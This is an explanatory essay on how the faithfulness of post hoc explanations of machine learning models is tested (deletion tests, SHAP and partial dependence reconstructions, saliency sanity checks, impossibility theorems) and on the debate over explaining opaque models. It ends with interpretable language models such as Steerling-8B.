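A feature attribution makes no predictions of its own, so researchers usually test it by changing the input and observing how the target responds. Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration describe such tests for AI in medical devices in *Evaluating Explainability* (2025). In single deletion, the tester removes or alters one feature at a time, and the output should change most for the feature with the highest score. In incremental deletion, the tester removes features one after another in order of importance. For images, Sarpong and Commey also describe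 the reverse, in which the tester starts with a blurred picture and restores the highest-scoring parts first. If the attribution is right, the prediction should recover quickly. However, a picture with a missing patch, like LIME's samples, may not resemble anything in the target's training data.

Lago and colleagues use "fidelity" to mean agreement with the model's internal mechanism, which is closer to mechanistic faithfulness. They distinguish it from plausibility, which is agreement with what an expert would expect. Suppose a classifier distinguishes sick patients from healthy ones using patient information in the background of the scan. A heatmap highlighting this information would look wrong to a radiologist but would correctly describe the flawed classifier.

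### High fidelity from a feature the target never uses

Rudin's example of the surrogate that relies on race shows that a surrogate can have high fidelity but low mechanistic faithfulness. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a model that uses only age and criminal history, which correlate with race, predicts rearrest for 80 of 100 black defendants and 20 of 100 white ones. A surrogate that predicts rearrest for every black defendant and no white one matches the model in 80 + 80 = 160 of 200 cases, a fidelity of 80 percent.

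An intervention test would expose the fault. If the tester changes a defendant's race but not their age or criminal history, the surrogate's prediction flips every time, while the model's stays the same. Testing the surrogate on more defendants from the same population would not expose the fault, because the correlation would still be there.

Rudin suggests calling such surrogates "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations. As a summary, this surrogate is useful to anyone checking for unequal effects, because it correctly shows that the model predicts rearrest far more often for black defendants. It is wrong only about what information the model uses to make those predictions.

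### The ceiling on additive explanations

An explanation's form can also limit its fidelity. Take the lending function from the previous section, f = x1 + x2 + x1 × x2, and suppose savings (x1) and time in the job (x2) are independent and each equally likely to be 1 or −1. There are then four equally common kinds of applicant:

| x1 | x2 | Target f | Additive summary x1 + x2 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
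| 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | −2 | 1 |

The average of f is 0, so its variance is (9 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 3. Because each feature has only two values, any additive summary can be written as g = a + b × x1 + c × x2. The error is then

f − g = −a + (1 − b) × x1 + (1 − c) × x2 + x1 × x2

Squaring this gives four squared terms and several cross-products. The cross-products all average to zero, because x1, x2 and x1 × x2 each average to zero and multiplying any two of them gives the third. The average squared error is therefore

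a² + (1 − b)² + (1 − c)² + 1

The smallest possible value is 1, when a = 0 and b = c = 1. The best additive summary is x1 + x2, and its R² is 1 − 1/3 = 2/3. No method can produce an additive explanation of this function with a higher R² for these applicants.

The agreement rate would not show this loss. If the lender approves applicants who score above 1, it will approve only the first kind of applicant whether it uses the target or the summary. The two therefore agree in every case, even though the summary gets every score wrong.

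The ceiling also depends on who applies. If the two features have a correlation of ρ, the same calculation gives an R² of 2/(3 − ρ). With ρ = 0.5, the best additive summary captures 80 percent of the variance instead of 67 percent, even though the function is the same. A fidelity score from one population therefore may not hold in another.

### Turning explanations into predictors

Selbæk and Hammer compared four explanation methods by trying to rebuild the target's predictions from each. Two of the methods, partial dependence plots (PDP) and accumulated local effects (ALE), produce one curve per feature. PDP sets a feature to a given value for everyone in the data, averages the target's predictions, and repeats this for other values. ALE adds up the effects of small changes in the feature, measuring each effect only on people whose real values are close to those being tested. SHAP and LIME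 produce scores for individual cases, so Selbæk and Hammer sorted the cases by feature value into 20 bins and averaged the scores in each bin to get a curve.

To predict a new case, they read each curve at that case's value and added the results to a constant. They fitted nothing else. A flexible model trained on the curves could have compensated for a poor explanation, so the measured fidelity would have partly reflected what that model had learned.

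The researchers used 13 real datasets, with 270 to 8,192 cases each, and nine artificial ones with controlled correlations and interactions. The targets came from four model families: random forests, gradient-boosted trees, neural networks and support vector machines (which draw smooth boundaries between classes). The table gives the average R² against the target on held-out cases from the real datasets. For the middle column, they shuffled the values along each curve, which keeps the sizes of the effects but attaches them to the wrong feature values. For the last column, they fitted one weight to each curve.

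| Method | Nothing fitted | Curves shuffled | One weight fitted per curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.798 | −0.416 | 0.823 |
| ALE | 0.713 | −0.741 | 0.806 |
| PDP | 0.702 | −0.654 | 0.805 |
| LIME | 0.540 | −0.218 | 0.762 |

The shuffled curves did worse than predicting the target's average, so the scores in the first column reflect the content of the explanations. LIME gained most from the fitted weights because its software shrinks the slopes, which left its curves with roughly the right shape but too flat.

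SHAP's lead over partial dependence depends on correlated features. SHAP did slightly worse on all five artificial datasets with independent features, by 0.005 on average. This fits the paper's proof that partial dependence curves add up to the best additive summary when features are independent. On the real datasets, where features are correlated, SHAP did better on 12 of 13, with an average lead of 0.096.

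A likely reason is that partial dependence plots also rely on impossible cases, such as the 20-year-old with 30 years in the same job. When trees extrapolate to such cases, their outputs stay within the range they learned, but neural networks' outputs can be badly wrong. With a correlation of 0.85 between features, fitting weights to the partial dependence curves raised R² by 59 percent for neural networks and by 3.9 percent for random forests. Selbæk and Hammer did not test this explanation directly. They also left out one real dataset because partial dependence failed so badly on it for one model that the result dominated the averages, and they concede that this removed evidence for their thesis.

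Correlation causes another problem when a developer retrains the target model, because two equally accurate models may differ in which of two correlated features matters more. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of the features can then be faithful, stable and complete all at once. A ranking that stays the same is wrong about one of the models, one that matches each model changes with retraining, and one that leaves the pair unranked is incomplete.

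### What the AUC figures measure

Selbæk and Hammer also scored the rebuilt predictors against the true outcomes instead of the target's outputs. The opaque models had an average AUC of 0.917, an additive model trained directly on the data had 0.900, and the predictor built from SHAP had 0.895. AUC requires a yes/no outcome, so these figures can cover only the eight classification datasets, on topics such as diabetes, spam and wine quality. The other five real datasets have numeric outcomes.

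Selbæk and Hammer think these results are some evidence against Rudin's position, because a lender could keep the opaque model's accuracy and still show applicants nearly everything the additive model would have shown. The accuracy advantage is small, since the opaque models would rank only about 17 more pairs correctly than the additive model out of 1,000 pairs of one positive and one negative case.

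The second half of the argument is weaker, because a model can predict outcomes well without describing the target. A plain linear model, trained without reference to the target, scored 0.883 and beat the predictors built from ALE and LIME. An additive explanation would also omit the reason for an applicant's refusal if the refusal depended on an interaction between features.

### Metrics that prefer worse explanations

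Developers can choose from dozens of metrics for explanations. Selbæk and Hammer tested whether six of them, including their own, could detect a degraded explanation. They added noise to an explanation's curves or shuffled them, then checked whether each metric scored the original higher than the altered version. Random scoring would favour the original half the time.

| Metric | What it rewards | Right after mild noise | Right after shuffling |
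|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | Scores that match the effect of replacing groups of features | 94.0% | 99.8% |
| R² of the rebuilt predictor | Accurate reconstruction of the target's outputs | 93.2% | 99.5% |
| Max-sensitivity | Explanations that barely change when the input barely changes | 95.7% | 95.6% |
| Infidelity | Scores that match the effect of small random changes | 75.7% | 34.7% |
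| Sparseness | Scores concentrated on a few features | 36.8% | 29.1% |
| Complexity | Scores concentrated on a few features | 34.1% | 28.3% |

Sparseness and complexity reversed the correct order in about two thirds of all comparisons. Noise tends to inflate some features' scores by chance, which makes the explanation look more concentrated. Neither metric was designed to measure fidelity, but software packages report them beside metrics that were, so a reader could easily mistake a better score for a better explanation. Infidelity generally ranked noisy versions correctly but usually gave the shuffled version a better score, because it mainly tests the size of the scores, which shuffling preserves.

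Max-sensitivity did well in this test, but it would give a perfect score to an explanation that is the same for every input, so it may do less well on explanations that are wrong in other ways.

### Randomising the network's weights

Some saliency maps are stable because they hardly depend on the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, a popular method, barely changed even after all the learned weights were gone. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without a trained model. Maps made from plain gradients, which measure how much the output responds to each pixel, did change. Adebayo and colleagues also trained a second network on shuffled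 labels to see whether the maps depended on what it had learned.

Researchers then began using the weight test to rank methods, but later work found it poorly suited to this. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that a method's result depends on the task. When each picture contained several objects and only one determined the label, Guided Backpropagation passed, as did plain gradients.

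Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) identified two faults in the test in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. A map of pure noise gets an excellent score, because it never resembles the previous map. Maps also score better the more they change when the upper layers are randomised, even though the lower layers remain intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the lake can't affect the output whatever happens above them, so a correct map should stay partly the same. When Binder and colleagues covered parts of the pictures instead, Guided Backpropagation predicted the network's response better than plain gradients did.

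Researchers still use the test, but as one check among several. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses it as a supplementary check and reports that maps from one of its own methods stayed almost identical when the last three layers were randomised. *Playing the network backward* (2026) still randomises the whole network but drops a similarity measure that Binder and colleagues had criticised. Lago and colleagues show why a second test is needed. They compared two heatmap methods on a network that finds lesions in synthetic mammograms. Both sets of heatmaps changed when the researchers disturbed the network or its input, but covering the highlighted area reduced the network's accuracy for only one method.

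Researchers now apply the same idea to other kinds of explanation. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that sparse autoencoders could get similar interpretability scores on trained and random transformers, the type of network behind language models. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a study in which standard brain-scan analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. The paper argues that researchers should test every explanation against explicit alternative hypotheses and report how uncertain it is.

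### Why SHAP cannot guarantee an answer about small changes

A refused applicant may want to know whether saving a little more would raise her score. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that for sufficiently flexible models, a large group of attribution methods can't reliably answer this. The theorem covers methods with two properties:

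- A method is complete if its scores add up to the gap between the prediction and the average prediction.
- A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate curves, each feature's score depends only on its own curve.

SHAP has both properties. So does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slopes along a path from a reference input to the actual one.

The theorem also assumes that features vary continuously around the applicant and that some of the people used to compute the average lie outside the range she asks about. It requires a class of possible models rich enough to combine any behaviour near her with straight-line pieces elsewhere, which neural networks of reasonable size can do.

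A model whose only feature is savings shows why the result holds. Suppose the applicant's score is 50 and the average score is 45. Completeness then requires the SHAP value of her savings to be 5. If she saves slightly more, her score rises in one model and falls in another. A developer can adjust the scores of people with very different savings until both models average 45. The SHAP value is then 5 in both models, so she can't use it to determine which one scored her. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features.

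Now suppose someone uses only the attribution to decide whether the score rises or falls. Let sensitivity be the lowest chance, across all models in the class, of recognising a fall, and specificity the lowest chance of recognising a rise. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin flip correctly identifies 50 percent of rises and 50 percent of falls. A rule that always catches at least 80 percent of falls must mistake at least 80 percent of rises for falls in some models.

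This is a worst case, and attributions might work better on trained models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, varied one feature at a time by up to 10 percent of its range, and checked whether attributions predicted the effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing.

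These findings are compatible with SHAP's high R² in Selbæk and Hammer's experiments. They combined hundreds of SHAP explanations into curves and measured how well the curves reproduced the target's scores, whereas the applicant has one explanation and wants to know how her score would change.

The theorem leaves several ways to answer her. Attributions are reliable for linear models, and a gradient is reliable for sufficiently small changes. For larger changes, the bank can run the model on altered applications. Bilodeau and colleagues give an example with ten features and a model whose output can't change faster than its input. About 20,000 queries would detect more than 90 percent of the models whose output moves by over 1 percent when the features change by 5 percent, with no false alarms. The number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features, so this works best for narrow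 questions.

### When an explanation rules anything out

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) proposes a weaker requirement. The applicant knows her own prediction and what class of model the bank uses. From this, she could list every combination of predictions that the model might give a random sample of other applicants. The explanation is informative if it rules out some of these combinations, at least for some samples, and uninformative if it rules out none for practically every sample of any size.

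| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient at one point | All smooth functions, even with a limit on their slope | Functions with limits on both the slope and how fast it changes |
| SHAP | Decision trees of any depth, and additive models built from them | Trees with a depth limit |
| Anchor (a rule that fixes the decision for most cases it covers) | Trees of any depth, if the rule has exceptions | Trees with a depth limit, or any trees if the rule has no exceptions |
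| Counterfactual (a similar case with the opposite decision) | Trees of any depth and all continuous functions, if a closer case may exist | Trees with a depth limit, or all of these classes if no closer case exists |

In the uninformative cases, the model can match the explanation and still do anything elsewhere. A smooth function can bend sharply right beside the applicant, so its slope at her position doesn't determine the prediction for even her closest neighbour. A deep enough tree can put each of the other applicants in a tiny region of their own. The result for additive models is more surprising, because SHAP recovers the height of each curve exactly. But if the curve can jump anywhere, its height at one value gives no information about its height at the next. Günther and colleagues prove that no finite number of additional explanations helps.

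The theorems cover tabular data and what a user can rule out with certainty. Günther and colleagues leave open what a user might conclude is probable after seeing many explanations, and they accept that uninformative explanations can still help users explore data or find bugs.

They conjecture that local explanations can be useful for every case only if the model is simple. This supports Rudin less than it seems to, because a model can be simple in their sense without being readable. A tree with a depth limit of 20 can have more than a million leaves, and SHAP would still be informative about it. A neural network with a proven limit on how fast its slope changes would also qualify as simple, although nobody could follow its calculations. The bank would have to establish such a limit and tell the applicant about it, which is a much weaker requirement than using a model she can read. It also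 gives her less, since an explanation counts as informative even if it rules out only one combination of predictions.

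## The case for explaining opaque models

Rudin would object to post hoc explanations even if they had higher fidelity. She argues that if a readable surrogate matched an opaque model on every input, a lender could discard the opaque model and use the surrogate. If the surrogate doesn't always match, some of its explanations are wrong, and an applicant can't tell whether hers is one of them.

This dilemma depends on Rudin's definition of an explanation as a second model that is supposed to replicate most of the first one's behaviour. Other kinds of explanation can be accurate without making the first model redundant, because they are not complete. Suppose the bank tells the refused applicant that its network would have approved her if she had owed $8,000 less. The bank can confirm this exactly by running the network on the changed application. The statement is true, but it could not replace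 the network because it covers only one change to one application.

Rudin also objects that even an accurate explanation may leave out what matters. She shows two saliency maps of the same photograph, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". The maps look essentially the same, so they can't explain why a network would prefer one label to the other.

### The charge of rationalisation

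In a 2021 article in *Science*, Babic, Gerke and colleagues called post hoc explanations of medical AI "fool's gold". Developers fit the explainer to the opaque model's outputs, so the reasons it produces need not have played any part in the diagnosis. Doctors who read them get what the article calls "ersatz understanding", a false impression that they understand the model better. Changing a few pixels of a scan can also produce a very different explanation. If the model makes a mistake, an approximate explanation may mislead investigators about the cause.

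Babic and colleagues would accept an opaque network that detects irregular heartbeats if it is more accurate than a readable one, and they want regulators to ask for well-designed clinical trials instead of explanations. Many doctors prescribe a drug without knowing how its trials went, because they trust the approval process. For decisions about fairness, such as which patients get a limited number of dialysis machines, Babic and colleagues would use an interpretable model even if it were somewhat less accurate. Anyone who defends post hoc explanations therefore has to show that explaining an opaque model is better than both using a readable model and using an opaque one with good trial results and no explanation.

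Fleisher restates the charge of rationalisation as an argument with three premises:

1. The explainer does not compute the same function as the opaque model.
2. The explainer does not match the opaque model's outputs perfectly.
3. An explainer that differs from its target in both ways probably does not provide a significant degree of understanding.

If all three are true, post hoc explanations provide no significant understanding. Fleisher grants that LIME's formula is linear while a deep network is not, and that their outputs sometimes differ. He argues that these differences don't prevent understanding, because scientists rely on models that differ from reality in the same two ways.

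### Idealised models in science

His best-known example is the ideal gas law:

PV = nRT

The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure P, volume V and temperature T of a gas to the amount of gas n, where R is a constant. The theory behind the law treats molecules as tiny elastic balls that take up practically no space and never attract one another. No real molecules are like this, but a student who learns the law still understands something new about how gases behave.

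Fleisher thinks that such deliberate falsehoods, which philosophers call idealisations, help in several ways. They make a model simple enough to use. They also show what can be ignored. A physicist who sees that the law sets attraction between molecules to zero can infer that this attraction hardly matters under ordinary conditions. And they let scientists isolate one pattern among many. Vampire bats, for example, feed neighbours that failed to find blood that night. Biologists explain this with a repeated game between two bats, in which those that return favours do best in the long run. The model assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. Population size and sexual reproduction affect real evolution, but including them would make the benefit of reciprocity harder to see.

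LIME's explanations have the same features. A person can compute the linear formula by hand. For pictures, LIME greys out the parts that made little difference to the result. It also focuses on small changes to the input, which are usually the only changes an applicant can make. On Fleisher's account, people understand why something happened if they have information about its causes and can use it. By that standard, a short formula showing what would happen if an applicant's debt fell may help her more than a complete list of the network's weights.

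### Where the idealisation breaks down

The analogy is weakest at the limits of the model, because physicists know where the gas law fails. For one mole of carbon dioxide at 300 kelvin in a 25-litre container, the law gives a pressure of 0.985 atmospheres. The van der Waals equation, which accounts for the size and attraction of molecules, gives 0.981. In a half-litre container, the gas law gives 49 atmospheres and the van der Waals equation gives 39. An engineer knows in advance that the gas law is inaccurate for compressed gas and uses the more accurate equation.

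The lending function from earlier sections, f = x1 + x2 + x1 × x2, has limits of the same kind. For the applicant with a value of 1 for both savings (x1) and time in the job (x2), LIME's formula was g = −1 + 2 × x1 + 2 × x2. Subtracting one from the other gives

f − g = (x1 − 1) × (x2 − 1)

The formula is therefore exact if she changes only her savings or only her time in the job. If both rise by 0.1, it is wrong by 0.01, and if both rise by 1, it is wrong by 1. Anyone who has f can work this out, but the applicant has only the two weights, so she can't know how large a change they are accurate for, or that they fail because both features change at once.

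She can't recognise the deliberate zeros either. Fleisher says that setting a factor to zero works as a signal because any competent user sees that the value is false and understands that the factor is irrelevant. Physicists, for example, know that real molecules attract one another, so they recognise a zero for that attraction as deliberate. If the applicant's employment history is missing from her list of factors, she can't tell whether it had no effect or ranked fourth on a list that shows only three.

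The bank could fix much of this, because it can query its network as often as it likes. It could measure where the formula holds and print that range next to the weights. Fleisher thinks explainers should meet the standards of other scientific models, such as predicting accurately. He concedes that in many current uses they may not, partly because methods such as LIME and SHAP often disagree. He claims only that nothing rules out post hoc understanding in principle. One could accept all of this and still forbid courts to rely on today's explainers.

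His account also excludes some surrogates with high fidelity. He counts something as a cause if changing it, with everything else held fixed, changes the outcome. Rudin's surrogate that predicts rearrest from race fails this test if the target never uses race, so it would be a mistake about the target rather than an idealisation of it. LIME changes the inputs itself, so it is less prone to this error than a global surrogate fitted to recorded cases.

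### Giving reasons, as people do

Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, defends explanations that resemble the network even less. When a city council bans tall buildings, people ask for the two or three considerations that persuaded the majority, not for scans of the councillors' brains. Zerilli argues that automated decisions deserve the same treatment, because they replace human ones and because brains are also too complex to follow. He thinks a short explanation is usually enough if it lets people predict what the system will do in other cases, even if it is incomplete and doesn't describe how the network computes anything.

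To get such an explanation, Zerilli suggests treating what a network has learned as a set of beliefs. A network that scores prisoners might "believe" that people over 21 whose offence has a seriousness above 8 are high risk, that many previous offences mean high risk, and that good behaviour means low risk. Someone who knows this can predict that a well-behaved 18-year-old with a first offence of seriousness 7 will get a low score. A prisoner could also use the explanation to challenge the decision. If the network associated Hispanic heritage with crime, that alone would be grounds for objecting. Zerilli thinks describing networks this way is worthwhile when it makes their behaviour easier to predict, and he does not assume that they have beliefs like ours.

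Zerilli says the predictions should be at least as accurate as those people can make from the reasons human decision-makers give. But he admits that it may be impossible to measure how well those reasons reflect people's real motives, so his standard doesn't supply a number that a regulator could enforce.

An explanation can also predict a model's outputs accurately and still be false. Zerilli agrees that citing race in Rudin's example would be misleading "in some measure" if the model did not use it, but he still considers the explanation valuable as long as it predicts the scores. That is reasonable for a sociologist studying who gets high scores, but a defendant who relied on the explanation would prepare the wrong appeal.

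Hatherley and colleagues likewise point out that we rely on human experts whose explanations often don't match how they reached their judgements. They also give an example that shows the limits of this comparison with humans. A manager rejects a plan to improve the company's technology because he is worried about his own role, but he cites a lack of money. Lack of money is a good reason to reject a plan, but employees who then find the money will be refused again because it was not his real reason.

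A bank's explanation can fail its customers in the same way. If the bank tells an applicant that it refused her because of her debt, she may spend two years paying it off and then be refused again. The bank can easily prevent this by running the network on her application with the debt removed before it sends the letter. It can't rerun the manager's decision with a bigger budget. In this respect we can ask more of a network than of a person, so Zerilli's standard of parity between the two is too low.

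Zerilli accepts that short reasons are sometimes not enough. Engineers repairing a malfunction need to know how the parts of the system work. A reviewer who learns exactly which correlation a system relied on may also not know how to interpret it if no existing theory explains it.

### Small surrogates as tools

In *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, Páez agrees that simple surrogates provide understanding but denies that they are idealisations in either of the usual senses. Scientists make the first kind of idealisation because a calculation is too hard, and they expect to restore the details when computers improve. Restoring all the missing details to a surrogate would produce the opaque model it was meant to explain. The second kind keeps only the causes that made a difference to an event. In a given context there is only one correct set of these causes, whereas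 many different small trees can imitate a network equally well.

Páez therefore judges a surrogate by what people can do with it. A person understands the target if the surrogate helps her predict the target's outputs, reason about what would happen if an input were different, and find changes that would alter the result. Páez also requires that the surrogate come reasonably close to the target's performance and that its developers test it on its intended users. Researchers often skip this testing. In a survey he cites, only 36 of 117 papers that evaluated counterfactual explanations included a study with users.

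He also argues that people need a picture of the whole model before explanations of single decisions are much use to them. An applicant who knows which factors counted in her own case can't say what a different combination would have done, whereas with a small decision tree she can follow another branch to find out.

One of Páez's examples is a random forest that classifies patients as at high or low risk of type 2 diabetes. Bastani and colleagues extracted a small decision tree from it. The tree performed worse than the forest but better than other simple models they tried, and people using it answered more questions about high-risk groups correctly than people using a rule list. Páez describes how a patient could see from the tree that lower cholesterol combined with less smoking would change her classification.

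Another of his examples supports Rudin's position more than his own. Jung and colleagues built a checklist for bail decisions from two facts, the defendant's age and any previous failures to appear in court. On a dataset of 165,000 cases, it did as well as random forests that used 64 features. A court with that checklist doesn't need a forest, or a surrogate to explain one. Bastani's tree is a better argument for post hoc explanation because it was less accurate than the forest it explained, so there was still a reason to keep the forest.

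### From the model to the world

Scientists who train a network on medical records usually hope to learn about disease, not about the network. Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that the main obstacle to understanding is link uncertainty, a lack of evidence connecting the model to the thing it models, rather than the model's opacity. For example, if a climate model has to compute factorials, the scientist who runs it doesn't need to know which of several methods the computer uses.

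She illustrates this with economist Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation. Schelling placed two types of coins on a checkerboard and moved a coin whenever more than 70 percent of its neighbours were of the other type. The board ended up segregated, even though coins stayed put when as few as 30 percent of their neighbours were of their own type. People can learn from this result without tracking the individual coins. But at first the model showed only how segregation could arise. To say that it explained segregation in an actual city, researchers needed evidence that people move house because too few of their neighbours are like them, and they found limited evidence of this only many years later.

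Sullivan applies the same reasoning to Deep Patient, a network trained on the records of more than 700,000 people. It was used to predict 78 medical problems, including schizophrenia, which doctors find hard to foresee, and raised predictive accuracy by 15 percent. One of its developers said, "we can build these models, but we don't know how they work". Sullivan replies that knowing every weight would not reveal why certain entries in a medical record are associated with schizophrenia. Researchers would need medical evidence that the patterns in the network correspond to something in the disease.

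Other philosophers have objected that Schelling's model and Deep Patient are opaque to very different degrees. Schelling's rule can be stated in a sentence, and anyone who uses a factorial function knows what it computes even without knowing how, but nobody can state the function that Deep Patient computes. This opacity also limits the evidence researchers can gather, because they can't test whether a pattern matters in the disease until they know which pattern the network uses. These critics accept that an opaque network can suggest hypotheses, but they deny that it can explain why a disease occurs while nobody knows what its predictions are based on.

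The objection seems right, and it gives post hoc methods a useful role in science, identifying what needs testing. But a good explanation of the network could not replace the tests, for a reason Oh and Jin give. Researchers establish that a model is reliable by comparing its predictions with real outcomes, and that an explanation is faithful by comparing it with the model. Neither comparison involves how the phenomenon itself works.

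Their main example is a study by DeGrave and colleagues (2021) of networks that detected COVID-19 in chest x-rays. The networks did well on held-out images but lost about half their performance at new hospitals. Saliency maps showed that the networks relied partly on the edges of the image and on the markers radiographers use to label left and right. To check this, the researchers swapped markers between positive and negative images, which changed the output far more than swapping random patches of the same size. The positive and negative images had come from different sources, and the markers helped to distinguish those sources.

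In that case the explanation was correct and the flaw was in the networks. People needed knowledge of radiology, rather than a better saliency map, to recognize that an opaque patch in the lung is relevant to the disease and a marker is not.

Oh and Jin then describe a fault that ordinary testing would not expose. Suppose that at every hospital researchers can reach, radiographers position sick patients differently from healthy ones. A network that detects the position and a network that detects the disease will make identical predictions on all the available data. The researchers could tell the two networks apart with a single patient who is sick but positioned like a healthy person, or with a ward that positions everyone the same way, but they would have to know enough about x-rays to look for such a case. Even a model that was right about every possible patient might reach its answers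 by a process that doesn't correspond to anything in the body.

An interpretable model can have the same problem. A three-line rule list that used the patient's position would be just as wrong about the disease, though a radiologist who read it would probably notice sooner.

### Faults and discoveries

Both sides accept that explanations of opaque models can produce hypotheses. Babic and colleagues exempt researchers who use explanations this way from their criticism, and Rudin accepts using opaque algorithms to explore data, for example to find out what accuracy is achievable. The questions are how often these hypotheses hold true when tested, and whether an interpretable model would have produced them anyway.

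The widely cited classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Ribeiro and colleagues planted the fault. They trained the classifier on 20 pictures chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, and LIME then highlighted the snow. This shows that LIME can expose such a fault, but not that it will expose one nobody suspects. Hatherley and colleagues acknowledge research suggesting that explanations may miss spurious correlations. The x-ray markers are better evidence because nobody had planted them and the researchers confirmed the fault in two independent ways.

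Readable models expose such faults too. Zerilli mentions a system that associates asthma with recovery from pneumonia. More asthmatic patients recover because hospitals treat their pneumonia more aggressively, not because asthma protects them, and a model that did not account for this might recommend sending them home. The finding comes from work by Caruana and colleagues (2015) on additive models, in which a doctor can read the effect of asthma directly. Rudin therefore has a strong case that no explainer is necessary for tables of patient data. X-rays are harder, because no short formula over pixels is readable. For images, Rudin favours a network that compares parts of an image with parts of training images. Such a network might have revealed the markers without a separate explainer, depending on which parts it learned to compare.

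Her position is hardest to defend where only an opaque model contains the relevant knowledge. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess entirely by playing against itself and became stronger than any human. In 2023, Schut and colleagues searched its internal states for concepts behind its choice of moves. They kept those that they could teach to another network and that seemed to be missing from human games. Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated these concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves, and tried new positions, and all four improved. Four players are too few to separate the effect of the concepts from that of practice. But the concepts could hardly have come from a readable model, since no rule list or scorecard plays chess at this level.

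In biology, researchers can check an explanation more directly, by experiment. Wong and colleagues (2023) tested 39,312 compounds for their effect on the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* and for toxicity to human cells. They trained neural networks on the results and used them to score about 12 million other compounds. For the most promising ones, an algorithm searched for the part of the molecule that accounted for the high score. The researchers used these parts to group candidates into families with a shared structure. They then tested 283 compounds in the laboratory. One family worked against strains that resist common antibiotics, and it reduced infections in mice.

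A readable model built on a list of chemical fragments might have found the same family. Wong and colleagues also didn't need to establish whether the highlighted fragments were exactly what the networks used, because they could test whether the compounds killed the bacteria. A refused applicant can't run such a test, so the accuracy of the explanation matters much more for her.

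## Language models with interpretable parts built in

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and scores every token in its vocabulary by how well it would fit at a given place. No rule list or point score can do this for ordinary text, and an additive model already fails on prompts of a few words:

| Prompt | Right answer |
|---|---|
| Repeat the word hot | hot |
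| Repeat the word cold | cold |
| Give the opposite of hot | cold |
| Give the opposite of cold | hot |

An additive model gives each part of the prompt a fixed number of points towards "cold" and away from "hot". Let r, o, h and c be the points for "repeat", "opposite", "hot" and "cold". The two prompts with the answer "cold" require r + c > 0 and o + h > 0, so the sum of all four numbers must be positive. The other two require r + h < 0 and o + c < 0, so the same sum must be negative. No additive model can therefore answer all four prompts correctly. Adding terms for pairs of words would solve this case, but a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has about five billion pairs, and in longer texts the right token can depend on dozens of words at once.

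A language model can't be simple enough to fit on a sheet of paper, so supporters of the restriction on the target ask that the network's own computation pass through components people can understand. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) defines this as having interpretable components on the path that produces the output, so that changing them changes the output. A probe, which is a small classifier trained to detect something such as anger in a network's internal numbers, fails this criterion. It may detect anger correctly even if the network never uses that information, and deleting the probe doesn't change the output.

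The criterion is not very demanding, because some information can bypass the interpretable components. Gao and colleagues also allow hybrid designs that carry this information through a side channel, and they acknowledge that these designs give up some fidelity for better performance. For any such model, one has to ask how much information goes through the side channel.

### A library of 33,732 concepts

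In February 2026 the company Guide Labs released Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters that extends the concept bottleneck to text. As of that August, it was still the largest publicly available language model with built-in interpretability, according to *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026).

Koh and colleagues could identify birds with 112 attributes, but general text needs far more concepts than people could list and label by hand. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes how Guide Labs automated the work:

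1. It cut 6.6 million documents into 44 million short chunks, and a language model gave each chunk 10 to 15 tags on average. This produced about 14 million different tags.
2. A program grouped similar tags into 80,000 clusters and discarded the incoherent ones. A language model named the rest, and near-duplicates were merged until 33,732 concepts remained, such as "Mediterranean cuisine".
3. A smaller model learned to recognise these concepts and labelled the whole training corpus, about 11 billion chunks.

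Since a language model wrote the names, Guide Labs checked whether people recognise the concepts. For each of 100 concepts, it listed the words unusually common in the chunks with that label. Nine people saw only these words. In 55 percent of their answers they judged that the words formed a recognisable concept, in 27 percent they were unsure, and in 17 percent they found the words incoherent. Eight people then rated possible names for 34 of the concepts without knowing who or what had written them. The language model's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, names written by people averaged 3.50, and the names of closely related concepts averaged 2.72 or less.

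So for these 34 concepts, which are 0.1 percent of the library, the names are at least as good as those people come up with. But the study tested the labels on the text, not the model trained on them, so it can't show that the number Steerling computes for "Mediterranean cuisine" tracks Mediterranean cuisine. To check this, Guide Labs had a language model compare a sample of concept names with the tokens each concept promotes most. The average match score was 3.77 out of 5.

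### How the concept layer works

The body of the network turns the text into a hidden state, a list of 4,096 numbers for each position. In an ordinary language model, a linear last step turns this list directly into a score for every token. Steerling has a concept layer in between, which rewrites the hidden state h as a sum of three parts:

h = k + u + ε

- k is the labelled part. The layer gives each labelled concept an activation between 0 and 1 and multiplies it by the concept's direction, a fixed list of 4,096 numbers. It adds up the results for the 32 most active concepts.
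- u is the same kind of sum for up to 128 unlabelled concepts, out of 101,196 that the model forms by itself during training.
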